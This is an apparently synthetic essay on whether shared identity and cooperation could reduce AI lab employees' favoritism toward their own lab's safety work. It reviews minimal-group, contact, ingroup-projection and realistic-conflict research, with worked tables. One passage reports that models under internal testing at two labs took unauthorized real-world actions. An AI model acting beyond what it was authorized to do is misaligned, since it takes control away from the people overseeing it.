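# Shared Identity and Cooperation Between AI Labs as Remedies for Favoritism Toward One's Own Lab

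## Favoritism toward one's own lab and the proposed remedy

Intergroup bias is the difference between how favorably people judge the members or products of their own group and those of another group. Social psychologists have mostly studied it between nations, ethnic groups and small teams in laboratories. It may also occur at the companies that build the most capable AI models, as own-lab favoritism, where employees judge their employer's safety work more kindly than a rival's. Psychologists have proposed two remedies for intergroup bias in general, a shared identity and cooperation on a common task. AI companies already take a few similar steps, such as testing each other's models and founding industry bodies. It is an open question whether these steps make their staff judge one another more fairly.

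### The labs and their safety staff

A lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These three also ranked highest in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies. The other six were Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year.

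Safety staff are lab employees who work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI models. Some test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend, or build tools for monitoring models in use. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) mentions two safety staff at Anthropic: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, and Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight.

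People who work at AI labs have to form opinions of other labs, and whether they judge a rival by the same standard as their employer affects, among other things, where they work. The labs compete hard for researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, and that Google DeepMind reportedly uses noncompete clauses to keep some of its own from joining a rival for six to twelve months. Someone who overrates their own lab's safety work may stay when they would otherwise leave.

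Favoritism also affects whose warnings people at the labs believe. Nolan reports that in 2026, models being tested internally at both Anthropic and OpenAI took real-world actions that nobody had authorized. A safety researcher at either company could easily see the incident at their own lab as a hard problem that honest people had run into, and the similar incident at the other lab as carelessness.

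The stakes are probably highest for a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that every such offer depends on other well-resourced companies stopping at the same time, on verifiable terms, and that no company has committed to move first. Employees have a reason to oppose a slowdown if they think rivals would cheat, and to accept weak verification if they trust rivals too readily.

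### Favoritism from a label alone

The classic evidence that group membership alone can bias behavior comes from Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol. As Otten (2016) recounts in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, Tajfel and his collaborators planned to start with nearly meaningless groups and add features until discrimination appeared, but it appeared before they had added any.

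Tajfel described the first results in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American in 1970. The participants were 64 boys aged fourteen and fifteen from a single school. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, they estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen, and the experimenters then told them they were, for example, "overestimators" or "underestimators". In a second experiment, the boys judged twelve paintings, and the experimenters put them in a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group". The assignment was random both times, though the boys did not know it.

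Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. The groups had no history, their members did not interact, and no boy could earn anything directly from his own choices.

The boy chose from a row of paired amounts, and his choice revealed his strategy. He could aim for equal shares, the largest total, the most money for his own group, or the widest margin over the other group. Otten gives an example in which the last two aims conflict. One option gives 12 points to the boy's own group and 11 to the other, while the second gives 11 and 9. The second option gives his group one point less and lowers the total by three, but increases his group's lead from one point to two.

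The boys favored their own group, and often accepted a smaller gain for it to widen its lead over the other group. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, reviewed this and later experiments and concluded that participants cared more about the margin between the groups than about their own group's absolute gain, although fairness also influenced them. Participants still favored their own group when Billig and Tajfel told them that chance had decided the groups, so a supposed shared taste in paintings can't be the cause.

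Critics have suggested that participants did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority showed any idea of the hypothesis in reports after the sessions, and that even they did not always behave as it predicted. Another objection, which Otten also lists, is harder to dismiss. It holds that participants favored their own group out of self-interest, because they expected its members to favor them in return. That would change the explanation of the effect more than its existence. The finding is fairly robust. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, describe a 2025 study that found favoritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied.

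A lab is very different from a minimal group. Its staff have a history together, see each other daily and often have a financial stake in the company's success, which should strengthen favoritism. But they also know a great deal about their rivals, while the boys in Tajfel's experiments knew only the group labels, and that knowledge may weaken favoritism. The experiments show that a label alone can produce favoritism, but they don't measure how much it contributes at Anthropic or OpenAI.

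A later experiment bears a little more closely on whose warnings people believe. MacDonald and colleagues, whose work Otten reviews, put preschool children into minimal groups and showed them a video in which one person named familiar objects correctly and another named them incorrectly. Normally the children then relied on the accurate person for the name of an unfamiliar object. They no longer preferred the accurate person when that person came from the other group and the inaccurate one came from their own. This is the failure to worry about, because group membership weakened the children's reliance on the person with the better track record, although small children learning a word are very different from engineers reading a safety report.

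### Mostly warmth, seldom hostility

Research on other groups suggests that own-lab favoritism is milder than contempt for competitors. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that much discrimination arises because people reserve trust, sympathy and admiration for their own side, without wishing the other side any harm. In an earlier study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, Brewer and Campbell had found that almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as trustworthiness and honesty. Yet how highly a group thought of itself had essentially no correlation with how much distance it kept from outsiders.

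Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), in *With Malice Toward None and Charity for Some*, found the same imbalance in a survey from the 2012 American presidential election. Among respondents who strongly preferred their own race, expressions of strong warmth toward their own group outnumbered expressions of strong coldness toward the other by about four to one for white respondents and by more than fifty to one for black respondents.

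Evidence from minimal groups is less clear. Otten reports that favoritism mostly disappears when participants hand out penalties instead of rewards, but Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, drawing on a 2017 meta-analysis, describe the results on this point as inconsistent. The surveys and field studies therefore provide better support for the claim that favoritism is mainly warmth toward one's own group.

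Warmth toward some people can still harm others. Greenwald and Pettigrew give the example of a manager reviewing two employees whose work is equally good and falls between two grades. The manager knows one of them a little, because their daughters are classmates, and gives that person the higher grade. The manager dislikes neither employee, but the other gets the lower grade, a smaller raise and no promotion.

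Safety work involves many judgment calls of this kind, such as whether an odd test result is alarming or whether a delay in publishing it was prudent. If staff judge their own lab too generously but don't judge rivals too harshly, their opinion of the rivals may be about right, and their mistake will be overrating their employer.

Warmth toward one's own group can turn into hostility toward others. Brewer names several conditions for this, including a sense of moral superiority, a perceived threat, and two groups holding the same values and judging themselves by the same standard, so that only one can come out ahead. Turner tested part of this with 144 male undergraduates, in an experiment that Tajfel and Turner describe. Teams of three discussed an issue, supposedly as a measure of verbal intelligence, and then rated their own and another team's work. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence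 mattered for them, showed more bias than science students, who did not think so. On some measures, bias was also stronger against a team from the same field than against one from a different field. Tajfel and Turner admit that the pattern was complicated, but two safety teams at competing labs look uncomfortably like two teams of arts students, because they do similar work and care about being good at the same thing.

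### Gap and error

The word "bias" covers two different things in this literature, and the difference matters for everything that follows. Tajfel and Turner use it for a gap: people favor their own group over another in what they think or do. Dovidio and Gaertner, in *Reducing Prejudice*, define stereotypes partly as beliefs that are factually incorrect, and that is an error: a judgment departs from what the facts warrant. Write *r* for the rating that an employee gives a lab, *w* for the rating that the facts warrant, and *e* for the error, *r* − *w*. Then

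$$r_{own} - r_{rival} = (w_{own} - w_{rival}) + (e_{own} - e_{rival})$$

The left side is the gap in ratings. In a minimal group experiment, participants are assigned to groups at random, so on average the groups deserve the same rating and the first bracket on the right is zero. Any gap must then come from error. Nobody can assume that two labs deserve the same rating, because one may be safer than the other.

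The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index ranked Anthropic first. On a scale that runs to 4.3, it gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. These scores average seven people's opinions, based on public documents and company questionnaires, so they aren't definitive. Still, an Anthropic employee who ranks Anthropic first may just be agreeing with informed outsiders. But an employee who concludes from that ranking that Anthropic's safety work is good has gone well beyond what the panel found. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, and both Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, which covers risks such as catastrophic loss of control.

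Lab staff also choose their employers, whereas Tajfel assigned the boys in his experiments to groups. A researcher who already thought Anthropic was the most careful lab had a reason to apply there, so part of any gap between how staff rate their own lab and how they rate others may have existed before they were hired.

This distinction complicates remedies. Suppose an employee rates their own lab 8 out of 10 and a rival 5, when the facts warrant a 6 and a 5.

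| Situation | Own lab | Rival | Gap | Error (own lab, rival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the facts warrant | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Before any remedy | 8 | 5 | 3 | +2, 0 |
| The employee warms to the rival | 8 | 8 | 0 | +2, +3 |
| The employee corrects the rating of their own lab | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The employee's rating of their own lab, an 8, is inflated, while their rating of the rival is accurate. If they warm to the rival enough to rate it 8 as well, the gap between the ratings closes but their error grows. Correcting the inflated 8 removes all the error, though a gap remains. Researchers who measured only the gap would therefore choose the wrong remedy.

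### The proposed chain

The hope is that staff of different labs who work on a common task will come to see themselves as members of one larger group, "people who make AI safe". They would then judge the other lab's work as fairly as their own, and so make better choices about jobs, warnings and slowdowns.

The early part of the proposed remedy is standard social psychology. *Moving Others Closer to Us* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) includes a diagram in which cooperation leads to a common identity, which then leads to favorable attitudes between groups. Psychologists call this the common ingroup identity model, and it builds on earlier work on when contact between groups helps.

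The diagram ends with *favorable* attitudes, but the hope for the labs requires *fair* ones. In Dovidio and Gaertner's account, a shared identity reduces bias by extending the benefits of favoritism to former outsiders (the third row of the table). They contrast this with decategorization, in which people come to see one another as individuals and lose some of their favoritism toward their original group. If own-lab favoritism is mostly an inflated view of one's employer, decategorization seems to fit better, because it lowers the inflated rating.

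The textbook diagram doesn't include the step to better decisions. Safety staff do not set company policy alone, and in the posts that Nolan quotes, Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure, which a friendlier view of competitors would not remove. More trust could even make decisions worse, because two safety teams that think too well of both labs have less reason to check each other's work.

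### What anyone has measured

No published survey appears to have asked lab staff to rate their own lab and its rivals on the same scale, so there is no direct measurement of whether they rate their own lab higher or whether such ratings are mistaken. The available evidence is testimony. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In Nolan's report, Coxon describes Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, also cited fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason companies keep building.

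This is roughly what own-lab favoritism would sound like, and it comes from people in a position to know. But Coxon was leaving and was describing what a whole workforce believed, and that belief might be correct. Similar statements from several labs would be stronger evidence. If the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each believed their own lab was the most responsible of the three, at least two of the groups would have to be wrong, even if we couldn't tell which lab was safest.

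## How a shared identity and contact are supposed to work

The hope that cooperation will make staff at different labs fairer to each other comes mainly from two theories in social psychology. One is Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common ingroup identity model, and the other is Gordon Allport's older account of when contact between groups reduces prejudice. Other psychologists expect cooperation to achieve little, or even to make rivals judge each other more harshly. An observer could check each theory's predictions at the labs, for example during a joint evaluation, in which labs test each other's models for safety problems and share the results.

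### The common ingroup identity model

Dovidio and Gaertner's model starts with the conditions under which groups meet: whether they depend on each other, how different they seem, what their surroundings encourage, and what people experienced before they met. A joint evaluation mainly changes how much the labs depend on each other, since neither can complete the exchange alone. It does little to change the surroundings, such as how executives talk about the other company.

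These conditions affect how people picture the groups. An Anthropic researcher working with OpenAI's staff might think of everyone involved as:

- one group, "people who make AI safe"
- two subgroups of one group, Anthropic's safety staff and OpenAI's
- two separate groups, "us" and "them"
- separate individuals

In psychology, recategorization means coming to see two groups as one larger group, with or without subgroups inside it. Membership in the larger group is a superordinate identity, which people share with their former rivals.

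A shared identity should make people stereotype members of the other group less, empathize with them more and help them more readily. Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus (2007), in *Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict*, trace this to an idea of the psychologist John Turner. People who think of themselves as members of a group see themselves as more or less interchangeable with its other members, which makes them like those members and cooperate with them. This happens in groups of any size, so enlarging the group should extend these benefits to more people.

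If this works for labs as predicted, staff who take part in a joint evaluation and come to see the two labs as one group will rate the rival's safety work higher, while their rating of their own lab will stay about the same. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, found this pattern with small groups of students. Merging the groups made former outsiders more attractive, whereas treating everyone as an individual made former fellow members less attractive. Merging would therefore not help an employee whose only mistake is overrating their own lab.

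Better attitudes may also fail to change behavior. In *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which white people's racial prejudice correlated only modestly with discriminatory behavior toward black people (*r* = .32), so differences in prejudice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in behavior. A researcher who comes to like a competitor's safety team may still oppose a slowdown that depends on that competitor keeping its promises.

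### Dual identity

Gaertner and Dovidio's model includes a dual identity, in which people feel that they belong to both the smaller group and the larger one. The two researchers later put more weight on this idea. Dovidio and colleagues explain that a single merged identity is hard to maintain when people's surroundings keep reminding them of the smaller group. People also get a lot from their original group and may resist giving it up. Stressing how similar the groups are may lead those most attached to their own to insist on the difference. A lab gives its employees a salary, colleagues and often shares in the company, so they will still think of themselves as its employees after a few weeks of joint testing.

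A dual identity should also help with generalization, which is when a changed attitude toward a few members of a group spreads to the whole group. Suppose an Anthropic researcher works with two testers from OpenAI and comes to see them only as fellow safety researchers. The researcher now thinks well of two people, but has no particular reason to think better of OpenAI. According to Dovidio and Gaertner, goodwill toward individuals can spread to their group when people remember which group those individuals belong to.

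Even then, people may decide that the individuals they met are exceptions. Dovidio and Gaertner note that people tend to do this when they meet an unusual member of another group, and keep the old stereotype for everyone else. This seems a serious risk for joint evaluations. Evaluators will mostly meet the other lab's safety staff, and could easily conclude that the company employs some careful people but ignores them.

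Groups of different sizes may want different things from a shared identity. In research on race and ethnicity, Dovidio and colleagues found that majorities preferred a single common group, while minorities preferred a dual identity. In practice, the minority in a single group often adopts the majority's ways. Staff at a small lab might suspect that joining "one safety community" means adopting a larger lab's tests and vocabulary.

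### Contact

Allport set out his theory of contact between groups in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). *Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew, 1998) lists the four conditions that Allport thought would make such contact most helpful: equal status within the situation, common goals, cooperation, and support from authorities. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) concluded that these conditions help together, but that contact can reduce prejudice without them.

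A joint evaluation could easily miss some of these conditions:

- **Equal status** requires that both labs get similar access to each other's models.
- **Common goals** are only partly there, because both teams want to find dangerous behavior but each company benefits if the other's model looks worse.
- **Cooperation** may hardly occur if the teams just exchange access and send each other reports.
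- **Support from authorities** is the easiest to arrange, since executives have to approve the exercise anyway.

Dovidio and Gaertner write that cooperation reduces bias when the groups complete the task successfully, each group contributes something different, and people deal with each other in a friendly and personal way. But in a joint evaluation, testers succeed by finding faults in the other team's product, which may strain the relationship.

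Psychologists have also changed their minds about why contact works. Allport emphasized knowledge, as did the American Human Relations Movement, which held "Brotherhood Dinners" each February so that groups could learn how similar they were. *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2008) compared three explanations and found that knowledge of the other group mattered least. Contact seemed to work more by reducing anxiety about dealing with outsiders and by increasing empathy for them.

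Contact may have less of an effect between labs. Safety staff at rival companies share a profession, and some, like Jacob Coxon, have worked at more than one lab, so they probably already feel little anxiety about each other. They may worry more about revealing a trade secret, and friendly contact doesn't reduce that risk. Empathy could help an engineer understand why a rival rushed a model release, but it could also lead the engineer to excuse a bad decision.

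Knowledge should matter more at labs than it does in this research. The studies measured whether people became less prejudiced, and learning facts about a group may do little to make anyone like it. But if the aim is for staff to judge a rival's safety work accurately, they need to know what that work consists of, whether or not they like the people who do it.

Contact may also change how people see their own group. People who learn how others do things realize that their own group's way isn't the only one, which Pettigrew calls ingroup reappraisal. This would be the most useful effect for reducing own-lab favoritism, because an employee who saw a rival run a more thorough test might lower an inflated opinion of their own lab.

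Friendship may be a simpler way to get the same benefits. In-Mind's *Intergroup Contact Theory* points out that most friends have equal status and work toward shared goals, usually without opposition from an authority. Friends at two labs may therefore meet Allport's conditions without anyone organizing a program. However, cause and effect are hard to separate. Pettigrew and Tropp note that prejudice also makes people avoid contact, although contact seems to affect prejudice more than the reverse. Staff who volunteer for a joint evaluation, or make friends at a rival lab, may already have thought well of that lab.

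### Why people may defend the boundary

Marilynn Brewer's theory of optimal distinctiveness gives a reason to expect resistance to a shared identity. The theory, introduced in *The Social Self* (Brewer, 1991), holds that people need both to belong to a group and to feel different from others. Someone who feels isolated looks for a group to join, and someone in a very large or vague group looks for a way to stand out. Small, distinctive groups satisfy both needs, so they attract the strongest loyalty. "People who make AI safe" could include academics, government testers and the staff of many companies, so the group may be too broad to compete with an employer for anyone's loyalty.

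Brewer argues that cooperation can seem threatening because it makes a group less distinct from others. People who depend on a single group for their identity may resist cooperating even when their group would gain from it. At a lab, these might be employees whose friends and money are all tied to the company. After a joint evaluation, they would be the most likely to insist that their own lab is different.

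Brewer thinks common goals can also backfire. Members of one group usually trust each other without thinking about it. When two groups need each other, their members start to think about trust and notice that they don't trust the other group. A common threat may then lead the groups to blame each other. Lab staff who give a competitor deep access to an unreleased model have good reason to wonder how the competitor will use it, and they would hardly have thought about this if nobody had proposed the exchange.

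In 1986, Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown proposed a way around the problem, usually called mutual differentiation. As Wenzel and colleagues recount, the two argued that people should meet explicitly as members of their groups, and that each group should be able to admit that the other is better at something. One lab might be better at studying what happens inside a model, and another at testing whether a model can break into computer networks. If each contributes its specialty, staff can be proud of their employer and still learn to respect the rival. Since everyone remembers who works where, that respect should also spread more easily to the rest of the rival company.

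It is hard to get people to credit a rival group with a strength that matters. Wenzel and colleagues warn that groups can keep favoring themselves by disagreeing about which qualities are important. An employee might readily grant that a rival lab writes clearer reports while maintaining that their own lab does the real safety work. Brown and Hewstone themselves conceded in 2005 that researchers had made little progress in explaining how mutual appreciation comes about.

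### Who represents safety?

The most direct challenge to the idea of a shared identity is the ingroup projection model, which Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel proposed in 1999. In their model, people compare groups by something the groups have in common. Wenzel and colleagues give the example of natural and social scientists, who compare themselves as scientists. Each group judges both by how closely they match the prototype, the ideal example of a scientist.

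But people can disagree about the prototype. Members of a group tend to treat their own group's traits as the standard for everyone in the larger group, which is called ingroup projection. For example, natural scientists may think that a real scientist runs controlled experiments, so social scientists look less scientific to them and less deserving of research money. The difference looks like a failing because both groups claim to be scientists, whereas it might only seem curious if they had nothing in common.

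Take two imaginary labs, North and South. Both sell powerful models, and staff at both want to prevent an AI disaster. North's staff see building frontier models, the most capable of their time, as part of safety work, because they think a model's dangers can't be studied until it exists. South's staff see building models as the way to fund safety work, and think a company serious about safety would hold back its next model until it understood the current one.

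Suppose everyone agrees that North is at 9 and South is at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 of how hard a lab pushes the frontier. They disagree only about where an ideal safety-minded lab would be on that scale.

| Who is judging | Their ideal | North's distance from it | South's distance from it | Lab they think best represents safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's staff | 8 | 1 | 5 | North |
| South's staff | 4 | 5 | 1 | South |

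Wenzel and colleagues use a similar calculation with many traits. If $x_{gi}$ is the rating of group *g* on trait *i*, and $p_i$ is the rating of the larger group on that trait, the group's distance from the larger group is

$$D_g = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_{gi} - p_i)^2}$$

A group's relative prototypicality is the other group's distance minus its own. North's staff give North a score of 5 − 1 = 4, and South's staff give South the same score.

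A joint evaluation would do little to settle this dispute. It might show that North is really at 8.5 and South at 3.5, but each side would still be the better lab by its own standard. No one can work out how biased the two sides are without first deciding what a safety-minded lab should do, and one of them may be right about frontier models. A better sign of projection would be staff who changed their ideal after moving from one lab to the other, with no new evidence about the risks.

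The dispute would also affect a slowdown. Wenzel and colleagues argue that people think the more prototypical group deserves more of the larger group's resources and privileges. North's staff could conclude that, if only one lab should stay at the frontier, it should be North, since it uses its models for safety. South's staff could say the same of South, arguing that it would be more cautious. The more strongly both groups identified with AI safety, the surer each might be that the other should stop first.

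Mummendey and Wenzel disagree with Gaertner and Dovidio about dual identity. In the projection model, people with a dual identity should be the most biased, because they care both about the larger group and about their own group's place in it. It may also matter who says that the groups share an identity. *Ingroup Projection as a Challenge of Diversity* (Wenzel, Waldzus and Steffens, 2016) describes research in which Spaniards felt more positive toward Eastern European immigrants when other Spaniards described both groups as Europeans, but less positive when the immigrants did so. A lab employee may likewise welcome talk of a shared mission from a colleague but resent it from a rival lab's chief executive.

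A vaguer or more varied idea of the larger group could limit projection. Wenzel and colleagues compare a varied group to a mosaic, in which even the smallest piece is necessary. North and South might agree that the world needs some people to study the strongest models and others to argue for holding them back. The leading group may reject this picture, however, because it weakens that group's claim to be the standard. A definition of safety is also too broad if it includes a lab's dangerous practices.

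### A profession that crosses company lines

Staff may not need a merged identity if they already share a cross-cutting membership, such as a profession, which groups people differently than their employers do. An alignment researcher at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI work for different labs but share a specialty, and they may have more to talk about with each other than with their own labs' lawyers. Brewer argues that people with several such memberships depend less on any one of them and so are less inclined to take sides along a single line. The sociologist Lewis Coser made a similar argument about whole societies in 1956. He argued that when conflicts crisscross, opponents in one are allies in another, so society is less likely to split in two.

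This works only if people in the same specialty are spread across labs. If one lab employed nearly everyone in a specialty, loyalty to the specialty would strengthen loyalty to the lab. People can also combine two memberships into a narrower one. Brewer distinguishes people who feel close to everyone in either of two groups from people who feel close only to those who belong to both. A researcher who identifies with "alignment researchers at Anthropic" feels part of a smaller group than either Anthropic or alignment researchers as a whole.

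Cross-cutting memberships may also explain why psychologists have found both good and bad effects of dual identity. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that dual identity tends to help when the shared group only partly overlaps with the original groups, as when pupils of different ethnic groups attend the same high school. It tends to do harm when the shared group fully contains the original groups, as when two banks merge and their staff compete over what the new bank should be.

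"People who make AI safe" can be either kind of group. It cuts across Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies also employ salespeople and accountants. But it contains both of their safety teams, so the teams may compete over what making AI safe means. A meeting for everyone who studies deception in AI models might therefore reduce bias more than a meeting between Anthropic's safety team and OpenAI's, even if the same people attended.

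### Competition for the same stakes

These theories all concern how people think about groups, but Muzafer Sherif thought the relationship between the groups mattered more. According to realistic conflict theory, people become hostile when one group can win only if another loses, and friendlier when the groups need each other to succeed.

Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* describes a 1954 experiment at a summer camp. The boys were about eleven and twelve, did not know each other, and came from similar, stable homes. The researchers split them into two groups and had the groups compete for prizes in a tournament. Soon the boys were calling the other group names, raiding its cabins and refusing to have anything to do with it.

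The researchers first tried pleasant contact by having the groups eat in the same dining room and watch movies together, but the boys used these occasions to insult each other. The researchers then introduced superordinate goals, which both groups badly wanted to reach and neither could reach alone. The boys had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film, and repair the only vehicle that could fetch food when everyone was hungry.

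After several of these tasks, boys in one group chose 23 percent of their friends from the rival group, up from practically none, and boys in the other chose 36 percent. The most hostile ratings of the rival group, such as "all of them are stinkers," fell from 21 to 1.5 percent of ratings in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other. The boys also bragged less about their own group, but their ratings of it did not change significantly. If lab staff reacted the same way, they would think better of rival labs, but their opinion of their own lab would stay about the same.

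The boys' tournament, however, was over when they began to cooperate, whereas labs keep competing for customers and researchers throughout a joint evaluation. On Sherif's theory, any goodwill should fade unless cooperation changes what the companies stand to gain or lose. Testing each other's models may not count as a superordinate goal, since each lab can test its own. A verified slowdown fits the definition much better, because no lab can arrange one alone.

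Sherif had also united groups against a common enemy in 1949. This worked, but he dropped the method because it risked larger conflicts later. Labs could unite in the same way against a competitor they consider reckless, but their bias would then shift to that competitor.

Competition can't fully explain favoritism, because the boys in Tajfel's experiments favored their own group even when they had nothing to compete for. Ending the race between labs would probably reduce it but not remove it.

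### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories could be right at once, and more than one could explain a friendlier mood after a joint evaluation. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask staff about each lab separately and about how they picture the groups.

| Theory | What it predicts when rival labs cooperate on safety | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common ingroup identity | Staff come to see one group and rate the rival's safety work higher | Staff see one group but rate the rival no higher |
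| Decategorization | Staff see individuals and rate their own lab less generously | Staff see individuals but rate their own lab as highly as before |
| Dual identity | Goodwill spreads to people at the rival whom staff never met | Goodwill stops at the people they worked with |
| Allport's contact theory | Bias falls, and falls furthest where the contact conditions hold | Participants end up no less biased than similar staff who stayed out |
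| Optimal distinctiveness | The staff most attached to their lab insist more on what sets it apart | The most attached staff accept a merged identity as easily as others |
| Mutual differentiation | Bias falls most when each lab contributes a different strength | Bias falls just as much when both labs do the same work |
| Ingroup projection | Staff who identify with both their lab and AI safety judge the rival more harshly, if the labs define safety differently | These staff judge the rival more kindly than others do, despite the disagreement |
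| Cross-cutting membership | Staff who identify with their specialty show less own-lab favoritism | They favor their own lab as much as everyone else does |
| Realistic conflict | Any improvement fades while the labs compete for the same stakes | Bias stays low although competition is as fierce as before |

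## Laboratory experiments on merging and preserving group identities

Psychologists have tested several of these predictions on students. In the main experiment behind the common ingroup identity model, published in 1989, Gaertner and colleagues merged some pairs of small groups, kept others apart, and split the rest into individuals. Merging worked well, but later experiments with groups that people cared about were less encouraging.

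### The winter survival experiment

The participants were 360 undergraduates at the University of Delaware, in 60 sessions of six people of the same sex. The experimenters led three of the six to one room and three to another, and neither trio knew about the other. Each trio imagined that their plane had crashed in the woods of northern Minnesota in mid-January. They ranked ten salvaged items, such as a gun, a newspaper and a can of shortening, by how much each would help them survive. The students worked alone for two minutes, gave their trio a name, and then had up to five minutes to agree on a ranking.

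The experimenters then brought the two trios together for ten minutes. They ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions.

| | Merged into one group | Kept as two groups | Treated as individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | Around one table, with the trios alternating | Around one table, each trio on its own side | At six separate tables, backs to the center |
| Name | A new name for all six | The names of the two trios | A nickname for each person |
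| Task | Agree on a single ranking | Explain the trio's ranking to the other trio | Explain one's own ranking to the other five |
| Who could enter a lottery for $10 | All six, if they beat another group of six | The trio with the better ranking | The person with the best ranking |
| News of the result | Before the ratings (they had won) | After the ratings | After the ratings |

The arrangements mostly worked as intended. Afterwards, about 72 percent of the merged students said it had felt like one group, 80 percent of those in the two-group sessions said it had felt like two, and 68 percent of those treated as individuals said it had felt like separate people.

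Each student then rated the other five from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them and how honest, cooperative and valuable to the discussion they were. Each also voted for one of the six to lead the group if the crash were real. The table shows the average of the four ratings and the share of votes, excluding votes for oneself, that went to members of the voter's own trio.

| Condition | Rating of own trio | Rating of other trio | Gap | Votes for own trio |
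|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 | 53% |
| Merged | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 | 37% |
| Individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 | 54% |

As in Tajfel's experiments, the gap probably reflects error. Every student belonged to one trio and was an outsider to the other, so the two averages in each row describe the same people and should match, unless students really behaved better toward their own trio. But the gap doesn't show whether students overrated their own trio or underrated the other.

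Merging reduced the gap by 0.32 points. Higher ratings of the other trio account for 0.23 of this, and lower ratings of one's own trio for 0.09. Only the rise was statistically reliable, so merging may not have lowered students' opinion of their own trio. Ratings of how valuable someone was to the discussion come closest to a judgment of their work. On that measure, ratings of one's own trio were nearly the same (5.46 and 5.45), while ratings of the other trio were 4.99 in the two-group sessions and 5.20 in the merged ones.

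If this carries over to AI companies, a shared safety identity would do more to make staff kinder to rivals than to make them stricter with their employer. That would help only staff who already underrate rivals.

Treating students as individuals lowered their ratings of their own trio by 0.41 compared with the two-group sessions. It also lowered their ratings of the other trio by 0.19, which Gaertner and colleagues had not expected. These students described the session as less friendly, trusting and pleasant than the other students did. An engineer who reacted the same way would become more realistic about their own lab but might become unfair to the rival.

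The votes also cast doubt on this approach. Each student could vote for five people, two of them from their own trio, so impartial voters would have chosen their own side about 40 percent of the time. Students whose trios had been merged came close to that rate. Students treated as individuals voted for their own trio as often as those in the two-group sessions did, although they rated the two trios more similarly.

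Gaertner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The students had not seen the outsiders work as part of a group, or they feared that a leader from the other trio would favor its members. The second reason would make sense at a lab too. A researcher at Anthropic could respect OpenAI's safety team and still not want it to decide which models are safe to release.

### How much was due to identity?

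Gaertner and colleagues admit that the conditions differed in many ways. The trios in the two-group sessions competed for a place in the lottery, while the merged trios could only qualify together, so Sherif's theory could explain the result even if the students' group identity did not change. The merged students had also just heard that they had won, which may have put them in a generous mood.

The researchers reply that good news should also have raised people's ratings of their own trio, but it didn't. They also point to an experiment Gaertner and Dovidio published in 1986, in which all the trios cooperated on a joint ranking and only the seating varied. Students who sat in alternating seats felt more like one group and favored their own trio less when they voted for a leader. Their ratings of how much they liked people showed only a tendency in the same direction. In another experiment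 by Worchel and colleagues, cooperating groups showed more bias when they wore lab coats of different colors than when their coats matched.

So identity seems to matter apart from competition, but the 1989 experiment can't show how much of the 0.32 is due to identity. Differences between students in the same condition suggest a modest role. Merged students who felt more strongly that they were one group tended to show less bias, but the correlation was only −.18, so the feeling accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in bias.

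The two-group sessions may be more relevant to AI labs, which continue to compete. Some students in these sessions felt like one group despite the separate names and the rival prize, and they too showed less bias (*r* = −.22). They rated the other trio higher than other students did, and their own about the same. This is mildly encouraging, although liking the other trio may have made these students feel like one group, rather than the reverse.

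The two-group sessions also look more like a joint evaluation than the merged ones do. Members of each trio explained their work to a competitor, listened to the competitor's explanation and then tried to improve their own answer. The gap was larger in these sessions than in the other conditions. But the experiment had no trios that competed without talking to each other, so it doesn't show whether the exchange helped.

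### Roles that cut across teams

A gentler approach keeps the groups intact and changes how roles are assigned. Suppose testers from two labs work on a joint evaluation, with some people writing the tests and others running them. Psychologists call the roles convergent if everyone from one lab writes tests and everyone from the other runs them, and cross-cutting if each role includes people from both labs.

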